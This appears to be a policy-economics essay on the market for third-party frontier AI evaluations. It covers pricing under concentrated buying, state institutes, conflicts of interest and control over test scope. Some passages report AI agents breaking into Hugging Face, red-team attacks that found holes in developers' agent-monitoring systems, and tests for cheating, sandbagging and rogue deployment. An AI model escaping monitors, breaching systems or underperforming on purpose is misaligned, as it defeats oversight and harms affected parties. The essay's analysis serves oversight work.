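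A state is also a single large customer, and its entry can make the market more concentrated even though evaluators gain a buyer. In the earlier example, four developers with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% gave a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 3,000. If a state enters and accounts for 20% of the new total, the developers' shares shrink to 32, 24, 16 and 8%, and the index falls to 2,320. If the state instead spends as much as all the developers together, the shares become 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5%, and the index rises to 3,250. Current government spending is closer to the first case, or well below it. Even so, a contract the size of Rethink Priorities' could easily be most of a small supplier's income.

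Government priorities also change with politics. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a ministerial statement on the change, stressed national security. In July 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. Being closer to the prime minister may protect the institute's budget, but it also exposes the institute to each new prime minister's views.

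CAISI has had much more trouble. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The center also stopped publishing its findings, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In October Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that a White House official had said three senior CAISI staff would move to the White House because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News said in November that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

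Critics of that arrangement fear that the White House could change or suppress the center's findings to please the technology industry. If they are right, an evaluator that replaces corporate clients with CAISI would still be subject to the companies' influence. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Both could be true, in which case CAISI might have more money to spend on contractors but publish less of their work.

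### Free state testing and paid private testing

A state institute that tests models for free may take work from firms that charge, such as private red teams, which sell the service of finding weaknesses and suggesting repairs. The AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that AISI's testing had found many vulnerabilities in developers' models and that AISI recommends ways to reduce risks (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

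Suppose a developer pays two firms $500,000 each to attack a new model's safeguards. A state institute then offers a similar test for free, and the developer drops one of the firms, so private evaluators lose $500,000 in revenue. If the institute buys $300,000 worth of test questions from the dropped firm, the net loss falls to $200,000, but the firm is now selling materials for the institute's test instead of its own judgement of the safeguards.

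Whether this happens depends on what the developer was paying for. A state test is a good substitute if the developer mainly wants to find weaknesses before launch, especially where officials can draw on classified knowledge, but a poor one if the developer wants a public report or needs an auditor to satisfy a law or a pledge. Embedded evaluators also do work that an institute of AISI's size could not easily do for every developer.

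Government testing does not appear to have displaced private evaluators on a large scale so far. AISI had already tested dozens of models when Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their private evaluations in the autumn of 2026. But the summer's security incidents probably drove that expansion, and private firms might have sold even more without AISI. A better way to detect displacement would be to check whether developers buy fewer private tests for risks that state institutes cover than for risks they don't, but that would require spending figures that developers keep confidential.

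OpenAI's request for more CAISI funding is consistent with the displacement theory, since a developer gains from free tests. It is equally consistent with a company wanting a trusted federal tester to reassure its customers, or to discourage states from setting up their own.

State institutes also compete with private evaluators for scarce staff. But AISI helps private evaluators by giving away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which DSIT calls an international reference point. A small firm that uses Inspect does not have to build its own software.

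### The September 2026 dispute over trusted evaluators

In September, after the summer's breaches, the White House favoured letting the industry find ways to police itself, according to Curi. It could instead have bought more evaluations, enlarged CAISI or required companies to hire outsiders. A White House official told Curi that the companies had the most expertise and understood what the government's voluntary framework required. "These people are not 12-year-olds," the official said. The official added that the leading companies had not agreed among themselves on what they wanted and were free to slow down their own models if they thought the situation desperate. Later that month, Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

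Under self-policing, it was still undecided who would do the outside checking. Some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety and benchmarking groups were too closely tied to the leading AI companies. Critics, whom Curi does not name, also singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for ties to effective altruism.

These complaints concern opposite biases. An evaluator with ties to a company might be too lenient, while one with ties to effective altruism would more plausibly be too alarmed, because many effective altruists worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

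One example was METR's investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Another example was an Anthropic employee who left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

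That reply addresses payment and the timing of the board seat, but not friendships, marriages or moves between employers, which are hard to avoid in such a small field. AI companies and safety officials said this in METR's defence, and argued that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating those developers' models. METR's published policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure lets readers allow for a conflict, but it will not satisfy an official who wants evaluators with no such ties.

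The suggested alternatives also had problems. Booz Allen, a large defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients, and its head of AI complained that many evaluations look only at performance and miss, for instance, how often a model writes insecure software. Elon Musk proposed that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, but some observers thought this unlikely between such fierce competitors. Henry Papadatos, the head of SaferAI, objected that the companies' disclosures depended on goodwill, which he thought was not enough. SaferAI has contracts with AISI and the EU, so it would probably gain from stronger public oversight, but his description of the American arrangements was accurate.

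The dispute adds a political risk to evaluators' government work. A firm could lose a public contract because officials distrust its staff's connections, however good its tests are. The White House accord at the end of September did not settle which evaluators the government trusts.

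## What concentrated buying does to the price of evaluations

In theory, a single buyer would pay less per evaluation, and buy fewer of them, than many competing buyers would. The effect shrinks quickly with each additional buyer. It also differs when a developer negotiates with one specialist over one job. Almost all fees are confidential, so the examples use invented numbers, in thousands of dollars.

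### One buyer

Evaluators' costs differ. A firm with idle staff might do a standard evaluation for a little over 100, while a busy one would have to give up better-paid work. Suppose that to get q evaluations a year, buyers must offer each evaluator

supply price = 100 + 10q

Buyers learn most from the first few evaluations and less from each further one. Suppose that one more is worth

marginal value = 400 − 20q

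When there are many buyers, none is large enough to affect the price. Each keeps buying while another evaluation is worth more than it costs, so purchases stop where 100 + 10q = 400 − 20q. The market settles at 10 evaluations and a price of 200.

A single buyer has to consider how its purchases move the price. Nine evaluations would cost 190 each, or 1,710 in all, and ten would cost 200 each, or 2,000. The tenth evaluator receives 200, but hiring it adds 290 to the bill, because each of the other nine now gets 10 more. The tenth evaluation is worth only 200 to the buyer, so the buyer stops at nine.

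Buying q evaluations costs q × (100 + 10q), or 100q + 10q². One more evaluation adds the derivative of that total, 100 + 20q, which rises twice as fast as the price. The buyer stops where 100 + 20q = 400 − 20q, at 7.5 evaluations a year (15 every two years), and must offer 100 + 10 × 7.5 = 175 for each.

| | Many competing buyers | One buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations a year | 10 | 7.5 |
| Price of each | 200 | 175 |
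| Evaluators' total income | 2,000 | 1,313 |
| Buyers' gain (value minus payments) | 1,000 | 1,125 |
| Evaluators' gain (payments minus the least they would accept) | 500 | 281 |

The price falls by an eighth, but evaluators' income falls by a third because they also sell fewer evaluations. The buyer gains 125 and the evaluators lose 219. The difference of 94 is the value lost when evaluations that would have been worth more than they cost do not happen.

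All of this depends on the supply price rising with quantity. If any number of evaluators would work for 200, a single buyer could not lower the price by buying less, and it would buy 10 evaluations, just as competing buyers would. A steeper rise gives the single buyer a larger discount. With a supply price of 20q, competition would still give 10 evaluations at 200, but a single buyer would take 6.7 at 133. Supply in frontier evaluation is probably steep in the short run, since few people can do the work.

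### A few buyers

Frontier evaluation has several buyers, and a few buyers can come close to the competitive result. Suppose n equal buyers each decide how much to buy, taking the others' purchases as given. When one buyer orders another evaluation, the price rises for everybody, but that buyer pays the increase only on its own purchases, Q/n, where Q is the total. One more evaluation therefore costs it 100 + 10Q + 10Q/n. Setting this equal to the marginal value, 400 − 20Q, gives Q = 30n/(3n + 1).

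| Equal, independent buyers | Evaluations a year | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 175 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 186 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 192 |
| 6 | 9.5 | 195 |
| Very many | 10 | 200 |

Four buyers pay only about 4% less than the competitive price, even though a market of four equal buyers counts as highly concentrated (its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 2,500). The discount would be larger if one buyer dominated, as Anthropic may come to do, or if the buyers came to share a view of what fee is reasonable. There is no public evidence that developers coordinate in this way.

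### The benefit to the public

So far the example counts only an evaluation's value to its buyer. Other people also benefit, but few of them pay for the tests. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders bear many of the risks of frontier AI and have little ability to scrutinise them. According to an article in Fortune (2026) that supports the proposed FRONTIER Act, insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks, and independent verification could make those risks insurable.

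Suppose each evaluation is worth a further 300 to the rest of society. The marginal value to society as a whole is then 700 − 20q. The best quantity is 20 evaluations a year, where this value equals the marginal cost, 100 + 10q.

Competing buyers would order only 10 of these 20 evaluations, because they ignore the 300 in public benefit. A single buyer would order 7.5. In this example, the uncounted public benefit accounts for 10 of the 12.5 missing evaluations and buyer power for the other 2.5, so most of the shortfall would remain even if buyers competed.

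The two problems need different remedies. Replacing the single buyer with many would raise the quantity only from 7.5 to 10. A subsidy of 300 for each evaluation would raise it to 20 in a competitive market, but only to 15 with a single buyer, who would still order fewer to keep the price down. A single buyer would need a subsidy of 500 for each evaluation to order 20.

Buyer power still does more harm here than one might expect from the loss of 2.5 evaluations. Without them, the buyer and the evaluators together lose 94, and everyone else loses 750 (2.5 × 300).

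The comparison depends on the real public benefit, which nobody has measured. If outsiders gained 30 from each evaluation instead of 300, the best quantity would be 11, and buyer power would be the larger problem. The benefit also depends on what happens to the results. A confidential test helps the public if the developer fixes the problems it reveals, but insurers can't use the results.

### One developer and one specialist

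Specialised tests of frontier models have no going rate. A developer negotiates with one of the few specialists over a particular job.

Suppose that the evaluation is worth 400 to the developer and costs the specialist 150. If the talks fail, the developer's own staff can do a test that is worth 200 after their costs. The developer will pay up to 200, since a higher price would leave it with less than the 200 it could get alone. The specialist will accept anything above 150. The deal therefore creates a gain of 50, and if the two sides split it equally, the price is 175. (It is a coincidence that the single buyer above also paid 175.)

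Without the in-house alternative, the developer would pay up to 400. The gain from a deal would be 250, and an equal split would give the specialist 150 + 125 = 275, which is 100 more for the same work.

With an equal split, the general formula is

price = (V + c + u − d) / 2

V is the evaluation's value to the developer, c is the specialist's cost, u is the profit the specialist could make from another client in the same time, and d is the net value of the developer's alternative. The price falls by 5 if improvements in the developer's own team raise d by 10, and rises by 5 if u increases by 10. In the example u was zero. If u were 50, the price would be 200 and neither side would gain from the deal compared with its alternative. If u were higher, the specialist would take the other job. Scarce evaluators can therefore do well even with few clients, if those clients want them at the same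 time.

The equal split is an assumption that suits two sides equally able to wait. A small firm that needs the fee to meet its payroll cannot wait long. If it got only a fifth of the gain, the price would be 160 with the in-house alternative and 200 without it. But a developer two weeks from a launch may be in more of a hurry than the firm.

A low price does less immediate damage here than in the single-buyer example, where the buyer got its discount by ordering fewer evaluations. In this case the evaluation goes ahead whether the price is 160 or 275, and the price only determines who gets the gain, at least until the specialist can no longer cover its general costs.

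Developers appear to have good alternatives to buying outside evaluations. Most expertise in frontier safety is inside the companies, according to Fortune's article on the FRONTIER Act. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing* and a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) in January that "there's no one forcing" the companies to work with outside experts.

A developer can also have a competitor test its models. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine oversight, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. These tests are close to what a specialist in scheming sells, but they would not satisfy a reader who wants an opinion from outside the industry. Their effect on a specialist's fee therefore depends on why the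 developer wants the test. A law that required an outside evaluator would remove the in-house alternative and push the price toward 275, unless several evaluators were competing for the job.

### Hidden quality and secret prices

Both models treat an evaluation as a product of known quality, which is their least realistic assumption. A finding that an AI model is safe may come from six weeks of careful work or from a few standard tests. Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Holz adds in *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, 2026) that the most important findings are the hardest to check, because companies mostly keep the results of tests on unreleased models to themselves.

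Prices can be low because clients cannot judge quality, even if no client has the power to push them down. Suppose a careful evaluation costs 200 to carry out and is worth 260 to the client, while a superficial one costs 100 and is worth 120. A client that cannot tell them apart, and expects half to be careful, will pay at most 190, the average of the two values. Careful evaluators lose money at that price and leave. Once clients realise this, they will pay no more than 120. This would happen with one client or a thousand, so low fees in this market would not prove that developers were using their power.

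Because its own staff understand the tests, a developer can often judge the work better than this example suggests, but readers of the system card usually can't. If those readers trust a superficial evaluation as much as a careful one, a developer that buys evaluations mainly to reassure them has little reason to pay for the careful one. Evaluators with strong reputations partly solve this, because readers can recognise their names without being able to judge their methods.

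The single-buyer model also assumes that every evaluator gets the same price, but Brundage and colleagues say that real contracts are individually negotiated and strictly confidential. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published require suppliers to keep "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" secret, so an evaluator bound by such a clause cannot tell another what it earned.

The prediction changes when fees are secret. A buyer that knew every evaluator's costs could pay each one the least it would accept. Hiring the tenth evaluator would then cost 200 instead of 290, because the buyer wouldn't have to raise the other nine evaluators' fees. The buyer would order all 10 evaluations, at an average price of about 150. Evaluators would be worse off than with a single buyer that paid them all the same fee, but no evaluations would be lost. Developers don't know evaluators' costs that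 precisely, but a large client that negotiates with many suppliers will know much more about fees than any one supplier does.

### What developers are known to pay

Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Evaluators receive money, free use of models, both, or neither.

OpenAI offers its outside assessors direct payment, credits for using its models, or both, but has not published the amounts. It says that payment never depends on the result, and the AI Evaluator Forum asks in its letter for the same rule in embedded evaluation. OpenAI's contract excerpts let suppliers reuse their work for research and teaching with its approval, but not commercially. This restriction matters for the price because a firm that builds a new test under such a contract would have to recover the whole cost from one fee, rather than spread it over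 several clients by reselling the test.

Some evaluators charge nothing. AVERI, a nonprofit that Brundage founded to develop AI auditing, took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. METR, which also takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, says several companies give it free access for research even when it is not evaluating one of their models.

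Whether free model access counts as payment depends on how the evaluator uses it. A developer that requests a test and supplies the model is only providing what the job requires. Access that the evaluator can use for its own projects is closer to income, because it replaces something the evaluator would otherwise buy. METR receives both kinds of access, since it uses the companies' free tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

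Payment in kind is also hard to value. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator credits with a list price of 300. Supplying them may cost the developer 100, and the evaluator might have bought only 150 worth with its own money. All three figures are reasonable answers to how much the developer paid.

Published values for access are rare. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists a March 2026 gift from OpenAI of access to ChatGPT Pro and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, worth an estimated $120,000. MATS trains AI safety researchers and is not an evaluator. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $600,000 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in July 2026 for a compute budget. That budget may pay for more than the use of developers' models, but it gives some idea of what an organisation that builds benchmarks spends on computing. Free access could plausibly save an evaluator hundreds of thousands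 of dollars.

An evaluator may accept a low fee because it wants the access. In the bargaining example, suppose that seeing an unreleased model is worth 60 to the specialist's own research. This lowers the effective cost of the job from 150 to 90, and the equal-split price from 175 to 145. The fee no longer covers the specialist's spending, but the access more than makes up for the loss. An outsider who saw only the fee might think the client had applied extreme pressure.

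An evaluator that charges nothing needs funding from someone else. METR's *Updates* page reports that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, for work that includes risk assessments and investigations of incidents. The page also describes a job whose cost an outsider can roughly estimate. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents internally, and found several new vulnerabilities. If each person cost $500,000 a year in salary and overheads (an invented figure), those six person-weeks would cost about $58,000, before any preparation, review or computing. At $2 million a year each, they would cost about $230,000.

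Precise contract values come mostly from governments, and AISI's awards cover jobs too different to compare. Anthropic and Accenture's planned investment is for building capacity, so it does not indicate the price of an evaluation.

### Competing with clients for staff

Salaries are probably the largest cost in this work, and the developers influence them. METR said in an appeal for donations that it needs researchers who follow the latest safety work closely, and that these people might otherwise work at a frontier company. It therefore competes for staff with the companies it assesses. METR called growing its team the main constraint on doing more and better work, and said that recruitment depended partly on fundraising because of the "skyrocketing comp" at AI companies.

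The only figure for AI companies' pay in the coverage of these evaluations comes from TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, which mentions $100 million packages for top researchers. Few evaluators would get such an offer, but a nonprofit would struggle to match even a small fraction of it.

Having only a few buyers does not always keep prices low. The frontier companies are among the few employers that want people with evaluators' expertise, yet pay for these people has soared because the companies compete hard to hire them. The companies may have less reason to compete for outside evaluations, since much of the benefit goes to the public, whereas hiring a talented researcher helps a company get ahead of its rivals.

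Higher salaries would reduce the profit of an evaluator whose clients can do the work themselves. The specialist in the earlier example has a cost of 150 and charges a fee of 175. If salaries raise its cost to 190, the equal-split fee rises only to 195, and its profit falls from 25 to 5. If its cost exceeds 200, the developer does the test in-house. This assumes that the developer's own test costs no more than before, which may be wrong, since the developer pays high salaries too. If the developer's net value from the in-house test also fell by 40, the fee would rise to 215 and the specialist would keep its profit of 25. The specialist's profit falls most when the developer already employs a safety team for other reasons and treats its time as nearly free.

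METR doesn't charge fees that it could raise, so it has to cover higher salaries from donations. The salaries developers offer therefore limit how much evaluation those donations can fund. Brundage and colleagues expect similar pressure on any future body that oversees auditors, which they think would need to pay more than government salaries. They also recommend training and accreditation to bring more people into the field. In the single-buyer model, having more evaluators would lower the supply price, so clients would get more evaluations at a lower price and some existing evaluators might earn less.

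### Why the prediction remains untested

No public record tracks the price of frontier evaluations over time, so public data can't show whether concentrated buying has lowered it. A useful record would list the fee for each job, along with the date, staff time, scope and level of access. Even the number of jobs is uncertain, because some developers do not name their outside testers.

Rising fees would not settle the question either. Suppose competition for staff adds 60 to every evaluator's costs, so that the supply price becomes 160 + 10q. Competing buyers would now order 8 evaluations at 240, and a single buyer would order 6 at 220. The single buyer's price has risen from 175 to 220, which is more than competing buyers paid before salaries rose but 20 less than they would pay now. Anyone who looked only at the increase would miss this gap and conclude that evaluators were doing well.

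Firms that red-team both frontier models and ordinary business chatbots could provide better evidence. If they charged frontier developers a lower daily rate than their other clients, buyer power would be one possible reason. Another would be that staff find the most advanced models more interesting and will work on them for less.

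## Who decides what gets tested

Besides a fee, a developer and an outside evaluator have to agree on which risk the evaluator will test for, which version of the model it will get, how long it will have, and how much evidence a conclusion needs. Control over scope is the power to make those four choices, and the two sides often share it. For example, a developer may pick the risk and the deadline and leave the method to the evaluator.

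Controlling the scope of an evaluation is different from influencing its findings. A client has influence over the findings if it can get an evaluator to drop a bad result or soften a conclusion. A client that controls the scope may never need to do this, because an evaluator can honestly answer the question in the contract without examining anything else. For example, a truthful report that a model cannot help a novice make a virus does not show whether the company would notice if the same model misbehaved on the company's servers.

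*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is one of METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the company's own account of the dangers from its models. The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication. There is no sign that Anthropic influenced the findings, but it controlled much of the scope because it framed the question and selected the evidence they read.

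METR had far more access when it reviewed another section of the same document, and it partly disagreed with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold that Anthropic itself had set.

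### Which risks get tested

In capability tests, developers typically check whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate serious hacking, or do AI research by itself, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Some developers also test for deception. The best-known outside specialists work on much the same risks. The Forum has similar priorities. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists four workstreams, which cover biology, hacking, the security of AI systems, and developers' safety frameworks.

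Governments mostly buy the same kinds of test, although the EU's tender also pays for work on manipulation and social risks. The laws and bills that would make evaluation compulsory are narrower. Illinois's audit requirement and the proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act both concern catastrophic risk, according to Kalkar and colleagues. They also describe a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophe, meaning at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They object that such thresholds put a "developer-defined evaluation agenda" ahead of harms that are already common. A bill in Ohio would instead let each licensed evaluator choose which risks to assess. Kalkar and colleagues oppose that too, because they think lawmakers should decide which systems need checking.

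The best evidence on neglected subjects comes from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, by Anka Reuel and colleagues. They scored how thoroughly reports covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A report scored 0 on a subject it left out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the results.

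The abstract of the version published at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, describes all 248 sources beyond the 186 release reports as third-party. Only 211 of them were fully third-party. In 17 others, developers tested their own models, and in the remaining 20 they tested their own and other companies' models together. The developers' reports scored 0.77 on average and the third-party evaluations 2.64. Only 8% of the developers' release reports covered working conditions. Reporting on bias and environmental costs had declined over time.

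Ten interviews with people at developers help explain how companies decide what to test and report. One interviewee said that bias was "not a priority right now", given the political climate, and that companies often run evaluations only if these help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. Another said that companies leave out environmental figures because they "don't want to make themselves look bad".

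The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 probably exaggerates the difference between developers' reports and outside papers. Reuel's team found the outside papers by searching for evaluations of these subjects and kept only peer-reviewed ones, but counted a developer's report even if it never mentioned the subject. The scores also measure how fully a report describes a test, not how good the test was, and a developer may run tests that it never publishes.

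The study's team considered reports by AISI, METR and Apollo Research, which had worked with developers' cooperation, but excluded them because they dealt with other subjects, such as biosecurity. This suggests that evaluators with privileged access have tested largely different things from evaluators who study social effects.

Academics already test released models for bias thoroughly without being commissioned, so for some subjects it matters less who the main buyers of evaluations are. But only developers know where their training data came from, what they paid their moderators and how much energy they used. If they neither publish this information nor let anyone check it, outsiders have no other way to get it.

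Outsiders have also seen little of developers' internal operations. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, most third-party evaluations have tested a copy of the model through an external interface, without access to the developer's live systems. METR ran the first pilot evaluation with that access in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

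Internal monitoring is the clearest case in which developers' control over access seems to have kept an important subject off the agenda. Outside evaluation of it came late, and a preference for testing severe risks cannot explain the delay, because a monitoring failure could itself be catastrophic. Developers have ordinary reasons to hesitate, since visitors may come across trade secrets by accident, the findings may create legal trouble, and the work takes up employees' time. The developer bears these burdens, while much of the benefit goes to outsiders.

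### Time and model versions

A developer can narrow an evaluation without excluding any subject, by allowing too little time. Kalkar and colleagues relay reports of "razor-thin" deadlines. These do most damage to the search for rare behaviour. Take a model that does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. The chance of seeing it at least once in n tasks is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

An evaluator that can run and review 500 tasks a day would get through 2,000 in four days, and would have an 18% chance of seeing the behaviour. A 95% chance takes about 30,000 tasks, or 60 days. The four-day report could say truthfully that the evaluator observed nothing dangerous. (The figures are invented, and they assume that every task is equally likely to bring out the behaviour. A clever tester would do better by choosing revealing tasks.)

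Limits on computing have a similar effect. OpenAI cites an AISI hacking test in which a model's performance improved by up to 59% when the testers raised its limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Performance was still rising at the higher limit, so the result was a lower bound on what the model could do.

Evaluators can face tight limits even when they work inside a company. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An emergency leaves less time to plan than a scheduled test, but the example shows why the paper recommends that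 evaluators agree on their access in advance.

The choice of version matters as much as the timing of the test. A test of the finished model comes too late to prevent harm during internal use and leaves little time for repairs. If the evaluator finds a serious problem two days before launch, the developer can add a filter but would have to postpone the launch to retrain the model. The result also goes out of date when the developer updates the model, which is why Kalkar and colleagues say an evaluation should apply only to a particular version in a particular use.

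Control over the timing of an evaluation depends on how it is scheduled. Under an ad hoc arrangement, the developer decides when to invite an evaluator. A fixed schedule, or a rule that a serious incident triggers an investigation, removes most of that discretion. An evaluator with the right to make unannounced visits chooses the timing itself. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, so that no single moment matters as much.

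Developers also influence whose models get tested by choosing whether to cooperate. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. None of the 15 covers a model from Google, Meta or xAI.

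### Buyers who help write the standards

The least visible part of controlling an evaluation's scope is setting the standard of evidence. This standard determines how hard an evaluator must look for a dangerous ability before reporting that a model lacks it, and what the evaluator must disclose about the search. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" has run ahead of the science. Until the science catches up, whoever writes the first usable rules may have a lasting influence.

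In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks evaluators to state exactly which claim they are testing. A test of a model's maximum ability needs a generous budget and the best available "harness", the software that gives a model its tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps. A comparison of two models needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for both. OpenAI also asks evaluators to check whether the model cheated, refused, had seen the answers before or deliberately underperformed. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the model at first appeared able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR discounted successes that involved cheating.

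Most of this advice makes OpenAI's models look more dangerous, since evaluators who try harder find more, so it does not read like an attempt to get easy tests. Still, OpenAI asks those who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own programming agent, and suggests Codex's open-source version as one possible harness for comparing different companies' coding agents. That harness may suit OpenAI's models best. The playbook also correctly warns that an attack with too large a budget could exaggerate a safeguard's weakness, but somebody has to decide how large a budget is realistic, and the developer has an interest in the answer.

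The playbook came out two months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In a footnote, it leaves open the large question of how outsiders should test for misalignment, or for what a model tends to do as opposed to what it can do.

OpenAI hopes that the playbook will inform national and international standards. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* links the playbook to OpenAI's testing partnerships with CAISI and AISI. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, lists supporting standards as one of its core tasks. It commented on NIST's outline for a testing standard in September 2025, according to its list of publications.

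*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's guidance, describes what the Forum's members do and does not prescribe rules. It still differs in instructive ways from a proposal by independent researchers.

| Question | Frontier Model Forum | *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* |
|---|---|---|
| When does testing happen? | When the developer expects a useful result | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents |
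| What may the evaluator see? | The minimum information necessary | Whatever it asks for, unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse |
| Where does the assessment start? | With claims about critical capabilities and safeguards | With the developer's internal systems and practices |

The last row matters most for deciding what gets tested. OpenAI likewise describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm claims about critical capabilities and safeguards or add evidence for them. An evaluator who starts from the developer's claims can show that they are false, but may never examine a danger the developer has made no claims about. The Forum does allow "open-ended" assessments, in which evaluators choose their own methods but have less control over which questions they investigate.

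Keeping developers out of this work would be odd, because they have seen more failed tests than anyone else. The danger is that a government short of expertise adopts the developers' draft because nobody else has a detailed one. Evaluators also write standards and have interests of their own. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, for example, was written mostly by people at GovAI, a research organisation and subcontractor on the EU's evaluation of weapons risks.

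### Whether concentrated buyers distort the agenda

Kalkar and colleagues argue that frontier companies largely dictate evaluations, including what gets tested, and that this favours the questions developers want answered over those that matter to everyone else. Blaming this on the small number of buyers assumes that more buyers would have asked different questions, and that the missing tests would then have taken place.

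Developers decide what gets examined in most tests that need their permission. They have less control over what outsiders can test through a public product, and an evaluator with a strong reputation can propose its own questions.

It is harder to show that the developers have chosen badly. Testing before release makes most sense for harm that nobody can undo. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, correcting it afterwards is too late. If researchers find after release that a model gives worse medical advice to some groups, the developer can still improve it, though people will have suffered in the meantime. Kalkar and colleagues rightly reply that businesses across the economy need evidence about the AI they use, but a bank or hospital can commission much of that evidence itself. It cannot commission a test of an unreleased model on virology.

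More buyers would make unusual tests more likely only if the buyers thought differently from one another. If each of four developers had a 20% chance of commissioning some unusual test, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. With 20 developers, it would be 99%. If they all reasoned alike and made the same decision, the chance would stay at 20% regardless of how many there were. Only the developer of an unreleased model can agree to have it tested, so the chance that a particular unreleased model gets the test is also 20%, regardless of the number of developers.

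There is some reason to think that the buyers reason alike, and that evaluators reason like them. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found many evaluators share social circles and views about AI risk with developers' employees, which could produce a "monoculture". Donors add to this, since many prominent evaluators share funders with the policy groups that call for more evaluations, as Leicht observes in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's o1 model. He also thinks everyone involved gains from alarming results about what models can do. The press reports them, evaluators get attention, and developers can treat a dangerous model as evidence of a powerful one. Careful work on how often a model actually misbehaves is less newsworthy. The break-ins of summer 2026 have probably weakened that last point by making models' behaviour front-page news, but the incentives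 he describes could still tilt the agenda towards dramatic risks, however many buyers there were.

The neglected tests would not necessarily appear if the present clients left. Leicht notes that ordinary commercial demand supports a narrower kind of testing, and that safety-minded donors sustained the more speculative work. A shop, for example, has no reason to pay for a study of whether next year's models might scheme. If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped inviting evaluators, there would probably be fewer tests of unreleased models rather than a better selection of tests. The present buyers could still crowd out other work by taking up scarce specialists' time, but a specialist in detecting deception would not automatically switch to studying content moderators' wages.

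### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR had more control over scope in the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It designed the exercise, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to take part. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. Because this question concerned the companies and the models they use internally, METR did not have to wait for a product launch to study it.

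Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR combined this with public reports, incidents companies had privately disclosed to it, and its own tests. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evidence on capabilities included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. The report also drew on the three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring.

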